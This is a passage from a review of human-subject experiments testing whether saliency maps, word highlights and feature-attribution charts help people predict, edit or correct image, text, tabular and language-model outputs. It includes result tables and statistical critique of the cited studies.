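Easy options cannot have caused the drop by themselves, because both conditions had them, but they do affect how to interpret it. Workers without maps probably relied on resemblance, which happened to work, and the maps may have led others to abandon that strategy. If all five options had been terriers, resemblance would have been little use, and the maps might have helped, hurt or made no difference.

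The result is harder to explain away for mistakes caused by the surroundings. In Shen and Huang's example, the classifier labels a bathroom "shower curtain" although it has no curtain. Highlights on the rest of the bathroom ought to be a strong clue, yet workers' accuracy on such photographs was 18 points lower with the maps. There were only 18 such photographs, though, and the significance tests treat photographs as the unit and ignore differences between workers. The 1,000 answers with maps came from 42 people and the 1,000 without from 63, so a few careless workers who answered many questions could have lowered one condition's score across all the photographs.

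Maps helped a little in a more conventional design. For *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020), Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues asked 64 people with technical backgrounds to predict whether a network would detect a cat or a horse in each of 14 photographs. Beside each photograph, participants saw 12 similar ones with the network's outputs, and half of the participants also saw maps for these examples. Layer-wise relevance propagation produced the maps by passing the output score back through the network and dividing it among the pixels. Participants predicted 60.7% of the outputs correctly with maps and 55.1% without (p = 0.045). Individual scores varied widely, so the true gain could be anything from almost zero to about 11 percentage points.

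Both scores are below the 71% that a participant would have scored by always answering "yes". The 14 photographs comprised six correct detections, four false alarms and four misses, and none in which the network correctly found nothing, so its output was "yes" ten times. A participant who always answered with what was really in the photograph would have scored 43%. The participants leaned towards this second strategy, expecting the network to be right 67% of the time.

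The maps seem to have weakened that expectation. Participants with maps correctly predicted 44% of the misses and 49% of the false alarms. Judging from the paper's other averages, people without maps predicted about 30% of the misses and 45% of the false alarms, and both groups predicted about 79% of the correct detections. If the maps had just made people more suspicious of the network, the group with maps would have done worse on the correct detections. Alqaraawi and colleagues warn that their design does not support firm conclusions about each type of output, so this evidence is tentative.

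*Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian teaching* (Yang, Vong and colleagues, 2021) uses the term *belief projection* for people's habit of expecting a model to answer as they would themselves. Participants chose which of two labels ResNet-50 had given each photograph, and two thirds of its outputs were wrong. Without any explanation, people predicted 85.3% of the correct outputs and 32.5% of the mistakes. Another group, who saw maps along with example images that an algorithm had selected to be helpful, predicted 78.9% of the correct outputs and 44.0% of the mistakes. Overall accuracy was 55.0% in this group, compared with 49.8% without explanations. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of the maps from that of the examples, though a further analysis suggests that the maps mainly helped people spot mistakes in familiar categories.

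That overall gain depends on the model's unusually high number of mistakes. If ResNet-50 were right on three photographs out of four, close to its normal rate on ImageNet, and people predicted its correct outputs and its mistakes as accurately as before, the explanations would lower people's overall accuracy from about 72% to 70%. The explanations would help overall only if the model were wrong on more than roughly 36% of the photographs. Balancing the test set, as Hase and Bansal recommend, stops people from scoring well by relying on their own knowledge, but it also gives extra weight to the cases where explanations of this kind help most.

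In *A Psychological Theory of Explainability*, Yang, Folke and Shafto (2022) later proposed that people draw conclusions from a map by comparing it with the explanation they would have given. In a preregistered study, this theory closely matched participants' predictions of an image classifier's outputs. The theory may also apply to the foxes, since a map centred on a fox's face is much like what a person would have drawn and so gives the viewer no reason to expect a wrong answer.

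### Learning from outputs

People can learn a good deal about a model just by watching what it does. *Do Explanations make VQA Models more Predictable to a Human?* (Chandrasekaran, Prabhu and colleagues, 2018) compared this kind of practice with attribution maps. The model did visual question answering, giving short answers to questions about photographs. Each of 280 crowd workers was given a single question, such as "Is it raining?", with 50 training and 50 test photographs. Some predicted whether the model would answer correctly, and others predicted its exact answer.

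Feedback after each training guess raised people's accuracy at predicting the model's success or failure by 13 points from a starting level of 63%. It raised their accuracy at predicting the model's exact answer from 21% to 51%, well above the 31% they would get by always guessing the model's most common answer to that question. Attention maps (the model's own weighting of image regions and words), Grad-CAM maps and charts of the model's confidence made no significant difference, with or without feedback. Because the 280 workers were spread over two tasks and many combinations of feedback and explanation, the experiment could have missed a gain of a few points, but not one close to the gain from feedback.

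The maps probably contained useful information. Chandrasekaran and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict the model's failures, and it reached 73% accuracy from the question and the Grad-CAM map, against 65% from the question and general image features. People did not extract this information, at least in the time they had. Feedback instead taught them about the model's habits across many images, which a map of one image does not show. For example, they learned that the model tends to answer "no" to "Is it raining?" whatever the photograph shows, and that it answers "What time is it?" with words like "daytime" instead of a clock time.

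Maps may even distract people from such habits. Im, Andreas and Zhou (2023), in *Evaluating the Utility of Model Explanations for Model Development*, asked people with machine-learning experience whether a classifier that detects trains and buses would change its output if part of a photograph was blurred. It helped to notice that blurring did not change the output when the classifier had found no train or bus in the original. When participants described how the model behaved, 83% of those without maps mentioned this pattern, compared with 12.5% of those shown SmoothGrad or Grad-CAM maps.

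Participants' predictions were correct 57% of the time without maps and 58 to 65% of the time with them, depending on the method and on whether the maps stayed visible during the test. None of the gains was significant. Im and colleagues also drew artificial "oracle" maps whose highlighting followed simple rules that revealed most of the answers. Even with these maps on screen, participants were correct only 68% of the time, which was also not a significant improvement. The reported percentages are consistent with groups of only five to seven people, so the study could have missed a substantial benefit. Its more useful finding is that participants interpreted the oracle maps in widely different ways, even though the rules were simple.

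One study of visual question answering had a clearly positive result for one of its two models. *The Impact of Explanations on AI Competency Prediction in VQA* (Alipour, Ray and colleagues, 2020) had people watch a model answer 100 questions about objects, attributes, actions and counting, and repeatedly rank how well it handled each of these four types. For one model, the final correlation between people's rankings and the model's real performance was 0.92 with attention maps and 0.61 without. For an older model, it was 0.81 with maps and 0.76 without, which was not a significant difference. Ranking four question types is a coarser task than predicting an answer, and participants had seen the model's answers and confidence, so they could partly judge the answers themselves. Each group had only ten people, and the two groups without maps differed by 0.15, so chance differences between groups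 could account for much of the result.

### Work from 2025 and 2026

Most of these experiments used network designs from 2014 and 2015, such as VGG-16 and ResNet-50, and no one appears to have repeated them on newer vision models. Recent studies of saliency maps with human participants tend to measure something other than prediction. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) had 65 graduate students rate whether maps gave enough information and made them trust the classification. In *Disentangling Hallucinations* (2026), 200 people saw a heatmap for a photograph containing at least two objects and said which one the model was focusing on. This tests whether people can read the heatmap, but not whether they could predict the model's output for a new photograph.

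*SketchXplain* (Zhang, Michelessa and colleagues, 2026) also tested how people read visualisations. It showed 176 people different visualisations of a face for a fraction of a second and asked which of six expressions each one conveyed. Their answers matched the classifier's label more often when they had longer to look, except when Grad-CAM maps were shown without the photograph. Zhang and colleagues note that this is not forward simulation, because participants reported what the picture conveyed and did not have to work out what the classifier would do. *ConSim* (2025) uses the same format as Colin and colleagues, but with a language model in place of the human participants.

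## Experiments on predicting and changing the output of text and tabular models

Highlighting words has done little to help people predict a text classifier's output. The evidence on tables is slightly better, but there is not much of it. These results are weak even though words and table columns should suit attribution masks better than pixels do. Colin and colleagues suspected that masks failed on the foxes because they show where the important pixels are, but not what about them matters. Text mostly avoids this problem, since a reader who sees "funny" highlighted in a film review knows which word it is and what it means.

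### Film reviews and income records

Hase and Bansal ran their forward and counterfactual tests on two classifiers. One labelled single sentences from film reviews as positive or negative, and the other used personal records to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. The 32 participants were undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics, and they gave 2,166 answers in total.

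Of the five kinds of explanation, only LIME was just an attribution mask. It showed participants five words or column values with their weights, along with a baseline and the total. *Anchor* gives a rule that almost guarantees the output, such as "the review contains the word 'bittersweet'". *Decision Boundary* shows a series of small edits that flips the output. *Prototype* shows the most similar of a set of reference cases, with importance scores for the words or columns. Prototype is itself a classifier, so participants in that group were predicting the outputs of a different model. *Composite* combines the other four.

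The table gives the change in simulation accuracy in percentage points, with 95% intervals. Bold marks the significant results.

| | Film reviews | Income records | Forward test | Counterfactual test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before explanations | 62.7% | 70.7% | 69.7% | 63.1% |
| LIME | +1.0 ± 9.6 | **+11.3 ± 8.8** | +5.7 ± 9.1 | +5.3 ± 10.6 |
| Anchor | +1.7 ± 9.4 | +5.0 ± 8.6 | +0.9 ± 10.5 | +5.7 ± 7.9 |
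| Prototype | +3.7 ± 9.7 | +1.7 ± 10.1 | −2.6 ± 9.6 | **+9.5 ± 8.6** |
| Decision Boundary | −1.9 ± 13.3 | +5.3 ± 10.1 | −0.9 ± 11.9 | +2.5 ± 11.6 |
| Composite | +3.8 ± 11.1 | +0.3 ± 10.3 | −2.1 ± 8.5 | +7.4 ± 9.4 |

LIME's gain of 11.25 points on income records (p = 0.014) is the best result for a mask, but the evidence for it is weak. The table contains 20 comparisons, with the first two columns and the last two dividing the same answers in different ways. Even if no explanation had any effect, about one of the 20 would reach p < 0.05 by chance, and two did. A Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of comparisons, would require p < 0.0025, or p < 0.005 if only the ten comparisons by type of data are counted. Neither LIME's result nor Prototype's (p = 0.032) meets even the looser threshold.

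The groups were also tiny. Ten combinations of dataset and method shared 39 test sessions, so LIME's result on income records probably comes from three or four people. Bootstrapping so few people gives a poor estimate of how much people vary, and an accurate interval may well be wider than the published one. Practice may also have contributed to the gain, since the round with explanations always came second. All five methods showed some gain on income records, averaging 4.7 points.

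### Why a table might be easier

LIME may do better on tables because every row has the same columns. Someone who studies 16 masked records repeatedly sees weights for education or working hours, and can gradually work out how the classifier treats them. Sixteen film reviews with five weighted words each give at most 80 words, most of which will not appear in the next review. Learning that "bittersweet" counted in favour of one film is little help with a review that doesn't contain the word.

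Counterfactual tests on text have a similar problem, because the edit replaces a word that has a weight with one that has none. In one of Hase and Bansal's examples, "sucks" became "bothers". LIME had given "sucks" a negative weight, and participants had to guess whether the classifier would treat "bothers" in much the same way, which it did. In another, "bittersweet" became "teary", two other words changed, and the output flipped from positive to negative. LIME's weights were all below 0.04 in size, against a baseline of 0.91, so participants could not tell from the mask that changing these words could matter. Only 7 of 13 answers were correct after participants had seen their explanations.

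Hase and Bansal did not test this account, and their data do not establish that LIME works better on tables than on text. LIME's gain was 10.3 points larger on tables, but if the two estimates are independent, the interval around that difference is about 13 points either way, so it includes zero. The text and tabular halves of the study also used different classifiers and different kinds of edits, and participants found the income classifier easier to predict before they saw any explanations.

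If the gain comes from recurring columns, it should be largest in the forward test, where people have to apply what they learned to new rows, and smaller in the counterfactual test, where they can look at the mask while they answer. Readers cannot check this because Hase and Bansal report LIME's results by type of data and by type of test, but not for each combination of the two.

### Editing reviews to change a detector's output

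Arora and colleagues gave people much more opportunity to learn. Each of 173 participants spent about 90 minutes with one of two models that detect fake hotel reviews, working through 20 training reviews and 10 test reviews. Participants received $20 plus small bonuses for success.

For each review, participants first guessed the model's output. They then saw the output and the model's confidence, and had three minutes to edit the review to lower that confidence and, ideally, flip the output. The confidence updated as they typed. In training, most groups also saw highlights, which updated too. Edits could not change the guest's experience of the hotel. For example, participants could replace "My husband and I" with "We", but they could not invent unfriendly staff.

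One model was linear. It gives each word $j$ a fixed weight $w_j$ and adds up the weights of the words in the review:

$$\text{score}(x) = b + \sum_j w_j x_j$$

Here $x_j$ depends on how often the word occurs in the review and how rare it is elsewhere. Highlights based on these weights are completely faithful because the model consists of these weights. The other model was BERT, a neural network from 2018 that reads each word in the context of the others. Some groups saw highlights from LIME or Integrated Gradients for BERT.

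Two more groups saw explanations from a linear "student" model. Arora and colleagues collected 13,700 more hotel reviews, recorded BERT's output for each, and trained the student to imitate those outputs. The student agreed with BERT on 88.2% of the reviews. One group saw words highlighted according to the student's weights. The other saw the same highlights plus a list of the student's 20 strongest words for "genuine" and 20 strongest for "fake".

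| Model and explanation in training | Simulation accuracy | Outputs flipped in training | Outputs flipped at test | Confidence reduction at test (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, none | 53.1% | 8.2% | 15.0% | 5.9 |
| Linear, its own weights | 54.5% | 36.7% | 16.0% | 8.9 |
| BERT, none | 57.1% | 15.0% | 12.4% | 9.2 |
| BERT, LIME | 56.4% | 14.4% | 7.7% | 6.1 |
| BERT, Integrated Gradients | 56.6% | 23.6% | 13.6% | 10.4 |
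| BERT, student's weights | 60.5% | 32.2% | 21.3% | 14.9 |
| BERT, student's weights and word list | 55.7% | 40.6% | 31.6% | 23.6 |

No explanation significantly improved simulation accuracy, and most groups did only a little better than chance. The result for the linear model is especially discouraging because unfaithful highlights can't explain it. Participants also had far more practice than those in Hase and Bansal's study, and could immediately test any idea they had about the model.

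The linear model's highlights raised the share of outputs that participants flipped in training from 8.2% to 36.7%. Part of this gain requires no understanding, since participants can simply delete whatever is highlighted. At test, without highlights, the group flipped hardly more outputs than people who had never seen any. It reduced the model's confidence by about 3 points more, but the evidence for this is borderline. Arora and colleagues call the difference significant at the 5% level in their text, but their table marks it only at the 10% level, with an interval from −0.2 to 6.0.

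The training results better reflect ordinary use, where the mask stays on screen, while the test results are better evidence of whether people learned how the model works.

LIME did not help participants with BERT even while its highlights were on screen, although participants followed them closely. In the LIME group, 67% of first substitutions fell on the most strongly highlighted fifth of the words, compared with 51% in the Integrated Gradients group and 47% in the group that saw the student's weights. But editing the words LIME highlighted lowered BERT's confidence less than editing those highlighted by the other two methods. LIME's failure therefore seems to be due more to its choice of words than to people's unwillingness to use the highlights.

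### A mask for one review or a list for all of them

An attribution is *local* if it explains a single output and *global* if it describes what a model responds to across inputs. LIME is local because it fits a new linear model around each review, so the same word can have a large weight in one review and almost none in another. The student's weights are global because each word has the same weight in every review. The list shows people the most important of these weights all at once.

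At test, people who had studied the list flipped 31.6% of BERT's outputs with their edits, compared with 12.4% for people who had no explanations, and this difference was clearly significant. People who had the student's highlights without the list flipped 21.3%, a smaller gain that was significant only at the 10% level.

A list has an advantage over a mask in this task because it suggests words to add. A mask can mark only words that are already in a review, so it can suggest only what to remove. Someone who remembers which words make BERT more likely to predict "genuine" can add them to any review. Participants did this at test, when about 18% of their insertions contained a word from the list, although the list was no longer on the screen. Forty words are also easier to remember than 20 separate patterns of highlighting.

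It is less clear whether global weights help when people see them only as highlights. The student's highlights outperformed LIME's, but this may be because they picked out words that mattered more to BERT. The linear model is a useful check because its weights are global and exact. Highlighting them barely changed how many outputs people could flip at test. Arora and colleagues did not try a word list for the linear model, which would have shown whether presenting the weights as a list is what helps.

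Even the list did not help people predict BERT's outputs. The group that had it scored 55.7%, slightly below the group with no explanations. A participant who could apply the full student model would have predicted nearly 90% of BERT's outputs, at least on reviews like those used to build it, so the student contained plenty of information that people could not use. Arora and colleagues suggest that participants may learn a few associations without understanding how they combine. To edit a review, a participant only needs to know which way a word pushes the output, but predicting the output requires weighing all the words in the review against each other, and most of them won't be on a list of 40.

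### When people can see a model's weights

When a linear model uses only a few features, people can calculate its output themselves. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) ran four preregistered experiments in which 3,800 people estimated apartment prices in New York, most of them with the help of a linear model. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment. For some participants the model used only the number of bathrooms and the floor area, and for others it used all eight facts. Some saw the model's weights, while others saw only its predicted price. For the ordinary apartments, the predicted prices were the same for everyone, so only the presentation differed.

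In the first experiment, participants guessed the model's price for each new apartment before seeing it. People who saw the two weights came closest, those who saw none did less well, and those who saw eight did worst. A second experiment found the same pattern with prices divided by ten to bring them closer to those in the rest of the country.

The calculation is short with two weights. At $350,000 per bathroom and $1,000 per square foot, an apartment with one bathroom and 700 square feet comes to $1,050,000, plus a constant. A model with eight weights takes longer to work through, and some of its weights look odd. For example, the total number of rooms had a negative weight because the model had already counted bedrooms and bathrooms separately. A fixed set of columns is therefore not enough to make a tabular model predictable. LIME showed Hase and Bansal's participants only five values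 at a time, which may have affected their results.

In a pilot for Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues' third experiment, participants estimated each apartment's price before seeing the model's price for it. Those who had seen the model's two weights with earlier apartments made estimates closer to the model's than other participants did. The researchers treated this as a flaw and changed the design, but it is also evidence that people can remember a short global explanation.

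The same experiments tested whether people could correct the model. In the first two experiments, the last apartment had one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet. The model overvalued it because it adds the same amount for every bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms. Participants who saw the weights stayed closer to the model's inflated price than participants who did not. The apartment was invented, so it had no true price, but people working without a model valued it lower than any group with a model did.

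The third experiment found no such difference. Its participants had estimated every apartment's price before they knew there would be a model, so they had already judged this one independently. In the fourth, 800 people used the two-feature model, and seeing its weights again made people worse at correcting it. Some participants also saw a message in red that pointed out the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Among them, those who saw the weights corrected the model about as well as those who did not.

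Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues attribute the harm to information overload, which distracts people from the apartment itself. But two weights are not much information, and people may instead have seen them as a justification for the high price, since three bathrooms at $350,000 each come to more than a million dollars. The warning and the early estimate would counteract either effect, so the experiments cannot distinguish between the two explanations. Whatever the reason, seeing the two weights helped people predict the model's output but made them less able to correct it when it was badly wrong.

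### Highlights for language models

A language model that continues a text chooses its next token from tens of thousands, and an ordinary mask may explain the least interesting part of that choice. Suppose GPT-2, a language model from 2019, continues "Can you stop the dog from" with "barking". The mask mostly highlights "from", which explains why the next word ends in "-ing" but not why it is "barking" in particular. Yin and Neubig (2022), in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, proposed masks that explain why the model preferred one word to a specific alternative. Their gradient version measures how each input token affects the difference between the two words' scores:

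$$g^*(x_i) = \nabla_{x_i}\big(q(y_t \mid x) - q(y_f \mid x)\big)$$

Here $y_t$ is the word that the model chose and $y_f$ is the alternative. For "barking" instead of "crying", this mask highlights "dog".

Ten graduate students in machine learning made 4,000 predictions about which of two words GPT-2 would prefer. GPT-2 was right on half of the items. The masks stayed on screen. The students were correct 61.4% of the time without a mask, 63.1% and 64.0% with two kinds of ordinary mask, and 64.6% and 65.6% with the contrastive versions of those masks.

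Using a regression that accounts for differences between students and between word pairs, Yin and Neubig report that contrastive masks did significantly better than ordinary ones. The raw figures are less convincing because each comes from 800 predictions, and two samples of that size can easily differ by 4 or 5 percentage points by chance. Even the best mask's advantage over no highlights falls within that range.

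The results on GPT-2's mistakes are more suggestive. Students predicted 48.3% of the wrong outputs without highlights, 47.3% and 49.8% with the two ordinary masks, and 52.3% with each of the two contrastive masks. Ordinary masks may have mainly helped people find the right word, while contrastive masks may also have given them some sense of where the model would go wrong. Each figure is based on 400 predictions, so the evidence for this is weak.

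No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested whether token highlights help people predict a current language model's outputs. Hong and Roth's small gain came from written explanations. *CafGa* (2025) lets users choose whether a mask scores words, sentences or their own groups of words. In its user study, ten people built explanations this way, and participants rated these the most helpful in 64% of comparisons, but the study did not measure prediction. The choice of unit may matter a good deal. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, which used a language model in place of human participants, naming the most influential sentence raised the share of exact predictions by 10 to 17 points, while naming single tokens made almost no difference.

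The closest recent evidence on global word lists concerns a language model's outputs, not its inputs. In *What's the Difference?*, Hedderich, Wang and colleagues (2025) showed people two groups of ten short texts and asked what the general differences were. In one task, the texts described doctors called Smith or Li, and the doctors' gender differed between the groups. In the other, the texts described harvests, and only the crops differed. Each participant did one task with the help of one or two words that occurred more often in one group, and the other task without help.

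Hedderich and colleagues analysed the answers of 47 participants, about half of whom did any given task without the words. Without the words, fewer than 60% of participants noticed the gender difference in the doctor task, and only 25% noticed the crops in the harvest task. The words significantly improved both results, but they also nearly gave away the answer, since someone who reads that "maize" and "beans" are more common in one group hardly needs to look at the texts. The words did less to stop people from seeing differences that were not there. In the harvest task, 54% of participants without the words reported at least one false difference, such as hard work or machinery, compared with 43% of those with the words.

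## Experiments with deliberately wrong or uninformative highlights

Attribution methods differ in sharpness, sparsity and visual complexity as well as in faithfulness. If people predict a model's outputs better with Grad-CAM than with SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM may describe the model more accurately, or its soft blobs may be easier to read than SmoothGrad's speckles. Baer and colleagues therefore argue that comparing methods cannot isolate the effect of faithfulness.

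Some experimenters avoid this problem by controlling the quality of the highlights. They keep the display the same but move correct highlights off target, or replace them with random highlights or those from a different model. Colin and colleagues used a placebo for a similar purpose, and Nguyen and colleagues used a heatmap computed without their classifier.

### Moving the highlights off target

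Each curve in Baer and colleagues' study had 200 points. It combined a random walk with the peak or valley that decided the output. This peak or valley was 30 points wide and at a random position. The random walk produced others of about the same size, so participants needed the highlights to find the one that decided the output. The researchers shifted the less accurate highlights left or right at random. At 85% overlap, 15% of the highlighted stretch covered a neighbouring part of the curve unrelated to the output.

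| Overlap with the true region | People | Mean simulation accuracy | Standard deviation (points) | People who stated the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | 69.0% | 23.7 | 14 |
| 85% | 51 | 62.5% | 17.9 | 17 |
| 70% | 50 | 54.4% | 13.1 | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | 52.5% | 12.5 | 2 |

Guessing would give 50% accuracy. Accuracy was clearly lower at 70% and 55% overlap than with fully correct highlights. It fell by 8.1 points (interval 1.9 to 14.2) when overlap dropped from 85% to 70%. It fell by only 1.9 points from 70% to 55%, and the data rule out a loss of 10 points or more. The effect of dropping from 100% to 85% is unresolved, with an estimated loss of 6.6 points and an interval from a loss of 14.8 to a gain of 1.7. This is unfortunate because real attribution methods could plausibly differ by about that much.

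Baer and colleagues see signs of a threshold somewhere between 100 and 70%. But the first two steps lowered performance by similar amounts, so the means would also fit a steady decline that stops once people are guessing.

Some participants learned to predict the outputs and others did not, a difference that is lost in the averages. With fully correct highlights, 23 of the 51 participants predicted at least 16 of the 20 outputs. The chance of doing that by guessing is 0.6%, so luck explains almost none of these scores. Most of the others stayed near chance. At 70% and 55% overlap, nobody predicted more than 15 outputs, and scores varied only slightly more than the 11 percentage points expected from guessing. Misplaced highlights therefore seem to have reduced the number of people who learned, rather than making everyone a little worse.

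Learning almost disappeared at 70% overlap, even though the highlights still covered most of the peak or valley. One possible reason is that the direction of the shift was random. Highlights shifted to the left show more of a peak's rising side or a valley's falling side, and highlights shifted to the right do the reverse. A participant who looked at whether the highlighted stretch went up or down would therefore find no consistent pattern.

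After the test, participants described the pattern they thought the AI used. Only 14 of the 51 who saw fully correct highlights named the local peaks and valleys. Twelve of those 14 were among the 23 good predictors, but nine other good predictors described a wrong pattern and two reported none. These 11 may have learned a rule they could not put into words, though short answers are also hard to code. Across the four groups, 23 people described only the heatmap and not the curve under it. They may not have understood what a heatmap is for.

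The study's precise design limits how widely its results apply. Because the simulated classifier was never wrong, highlights that correctly showed what it relied on also showed what mattered for the task. These can differ, as when a mask correctly shows that a classifier relied on the snow behind a husky. The study also covers only one kind of data and one kind of highlighting error, a sideways shift, whereas real methods may scatter noise or consistently miss a feature.

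The study had no group without highlights. Such a group would probably have scored near 50%, given how well the random walk hid the relevant region. If so, the badly misplaced highlights neither helped nor hurt people's scores.

### Real maps of a model with a known answer

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, kept the real maps and varied the model's training instead. They trained four networks on photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a caption written into each image. For one network the caption always named the object, and for the others they replaced some or all of the captions with random words. They then tested each network on photographs without captions. If its accuracy held up, it had been relying on the picture. For cabs, all four networks relied more on the picture than on the caption, including the one whose captions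 had always been right.

Fifty crowd workers each judged one of two networks, the first trained with perfect captions and the second with entirely random ones. In each of six tasks, a worker saw four photographs with attribution maps from Integrated Gradients or SmoothGrad, and rated how much the picture and the caption mattered to the network. The workers correctly identified which mattered more 52% of the time, when chance would give 50%. They were "very confident" about as often when they were wrong as when they were right.

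Workers never reached the right answer with both attribution methods for the same class and network. For cabs, workers thought the caption mattered more to the network trained with perfect captions and saw no difference for the other network.

Fifty workers doing six tasks each give 300 answers. Even if these were all independent, the true rate could be as high as 58%, so the maps may have conveyed a little information. It is also unclear whether the maps lacked the answer or the workers misread them. A caption is small and has sharp edges, while the object is large, and a heatmap doesn't show how to weigh a few bright pixels against many faint ones. Adding up each map's values over the caption and over the object would have shown whether the maps contained the answer. The known answer is also approximate, because the networks' training data included no photographs without captions.

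### Faulty maps beside good predictions

Workers in that experiment had only the maps to work from. People who use a model in practice also see its output and can often judge whether it looks right. *Are Visual Explanations Useful?* (Chu, Roy and Andreas, 2020) tested whether faulty maps change how people use a model's advice.

Chu and colleagues had 1,058 crowd workers guess people's ages from photographs. Most workers also saw a neural network's guess, and some saw one of three kinds of map. The *strong* maps came from that network, using Integrated Gradients, and mostly marked the eyes, the mouth and lines on the face. The *spurious* maps came from a second network, trained on photographs whose background brightness depended on the person's age, and often marked the background. The *random* maps were blobs near the edge of the photograph. The guess always came from the first network, so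 only the maps differed.

Chu and colleagues measured trust as the distance between a worker's guess and the network's prediction. The last column shows how the maps changed this distance, so a negative number means more trust. The brackets give 95% intervals.

| Workers saw | Mean error (years) | Change in distance from the network's guess (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph only | 10.0 (9.4 to 10.5) | – |
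| Network's guess | 8.4 (7.8 to 9.0) | – |
| Guess and strong map | 8.0 (7.5 to 8.5) | −0.4 (−1.1 to 0.4) |
| Guess and spurious map | 8.5 (8.0 to 9.1) | +0.5 (−0.4 to 1.2) |
| Guess and random map | 8.7 (8.1 to 9.2) | +0.5 (−0.3 to 1.5) |

Seeing the network's guess made people more accurate. Adding a map of any kind did not significantly change accuracy or trust, and the three kinds of map did not differ significantly from each other.

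The estimates fall in the expected order, and the intervals are wide enough to include real effects. Random maps could have moved people up to 1.5 years further from the network's guess, about 40% of the baseline distance in the regression. But results from other groups in the experiment suggest that differences of this size arise easily. Workers who saw random maps without any statement of the network's accuracy had a mean error of 8.0 years, the same as those with strong maps. So did workers who saw no map but saw the network presented as "Pat the AI", with a picture of a robot.

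Some workers noticed that the maps were faulty. One described them as "totally out of whack, like on the wall". Another thought the network had done badly at finding the face but accepted its age estimates because they sounded about right. On average, though, workers rated the random maps 4.71 out of 7 for being reasonable and easy to understand, compared with 5.37 for the strong maps.

The network's guesses were useful whichever map appeared beside them, so workers who rejected them because of a faulty map would have lost good advice. But workers did not know that the maps came from somewhere other than the network making the guesses. To them, a map that marked the wall was evidence that the network was using the wall, yet it had little effect on most of them. Pairing the spurious maps with the spurious network's own guesses would have tested whether the maps protect people from a bad model.

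### Random weights as a placebo

Random weights beside sensible column names are much harder to spot than a map that marks the wall. *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations* (Dinu, Bigham and Kolter, 2020) used such weights as a placebo with 796 crowd workers. In each of ten trials, a worker saw an Airbnb listing and two models' predictions of its nightly price, with the error of each. A bar chart under each prediction showed the features that mattered most to that model. The worker had to pick which model would be more accurate on new listings.

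One of the two models was trained on New York listings and the other on Los Angeles listings. Dinu and colleagues tested both on New York listings, where the New York model was more accurate. Some workers saw the weights of ridge or lasso regressions, two kinds of linear model. Others saw weights from SHAP, an attribution method that divides a prediction among the features. The placebo group saw random numbers. The models used either 19 numeric features or 27 features that included categories such as room type.

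| Weights shown | Correct choices, 19 features | Correct choices, 27 features |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 49.5% | 60.2% |
| Ridge | 55.1% | 46.7% |
| Lasso | 54.1% | 54.3% |
| SHAP | 52.6% | 69.5% |

Workers in the placebo group, who saw random weights with no information in them, still chose correctly 60.2% of the time with the larger set. Dinu and colleagues suspect that these workers chose the model with the smaller error on the listing in front of them, although the instructions warned against it. That strategy would be right on six of the ten listings with the larger set and five with the smaller one, very close to the group's actual scores. With the larger set, workers shown SHAP scored almost 20 points above chance but 9 points above the placebo group, while those shown ridge weights scored 13.5 points below the placebo group.

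Even the 9 points may not be due to SHAP, because different explanations came with different models. With the larger feature set, the two models in the SHAP condition had accuracy scores of 0.65 and 0.29 on the New York listings, while the two ridge models had 0.61 and 0.46. The wider gap between the SHAP models may have made the better one easier to recognise from its errors alone. With the smaller set, the two ridge models scored 0.448 and 0.440, so there was almost no difference for workers to find. The placebo controls for the look of the bar charts, but not for how hard it was to choose between the models.

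Each feature set also had only ten listings. Dinu and colleagues found that differences between listings outweighed almost every effect of the explanations, so ten other listings might have produced a different ranking.

### What a benefit can mean

Uninformative highlights can also make people agree with a model more often. Lai and Tan (2018), in *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, had crowd workers decide whether hotel reviews were genuine, with the help of a linear classifier that was right 87% of the time. Workers followed the classifier's label 78.7% of the time when the words that most influenced it were highlighted, and 73.4% when random words were highlighted. Both rates were significantly higher than when workers saw only the label. The content of the real highlights therefore accounted for only part of their effect.

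Agreement with a good classifier raises accuracy by itself. Suppose the classifier is right on a share $a$ of the reviews, and a worker follows it at the same rate $t$ whether it is right or wrong. Then

$$\text{worker's accuracy} = a\,t + (1-a)(1-t)$$

With $a = 0.87$, raising $t$ from 0.734 to 0.787 raises accuracy from 67.3 to 71.2%. Lai and Tan's workers scored 72.5% with the real highlights, hardly more than this formula predicts for someone who cannot tell the classifier's correct labels from its wrong ones. If the classifier were wrong more often than right, the same increase in agreement would lower accuracy. Highlights that improve people's final decisions in an experiment may only have made people more willing to follow a model that was better at the task than they were.

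Random highlights can lower people's trust in a classifier. For *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust in AI*, Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert (2019) analysed the answers of 286 people who judged whether tweets were offensive, first alone and then with a classifier's labels. When the classifier was 76% accurate, random highlights lowered people's trust ratings from 2.6 to 2.2, while faithful highlights left them at 2.6. Chu and colleagues' result was different, perhaps because they measured trust by what people did.

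The two measures gave conflicting results even within Papenmeier and colleagues' study. With a 97% accurate classifier, both kinds of highlights lowered trust ratings slightly. Yet people who saw faithful highlights switched from a correct judgement to a wrong label in 36% of the cases where they could have, compared with 17% for random highlights and 6% for no highlights. These percentages rest on very few cases, because each group had about 32 people and each person had only one chance to switch in 15 tweets, but they suggest that faithful highlights can lead people to accept a wrong answer.

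Papenmeier and colleagues cite a 1978 psychology experiment by Langer, Blank and Chanowitz, in which people complied with a request more often when it came with a reason, even an empty one. When complying had larger consequences, a good reason worked better than an empty one. Crowd workers judging a few reviews for small sums have little at stake, so they may be more willing to accept random highlights than professionals would be.

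Any benefit from highlights may also depend on other details of the experiment. *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (2022) modified an earlier study of online fraud detection to match real use more closely. It reached very different conclusions from the original, finding no evidence that any of three explanation methods added any benefit.

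### What a null result can mean

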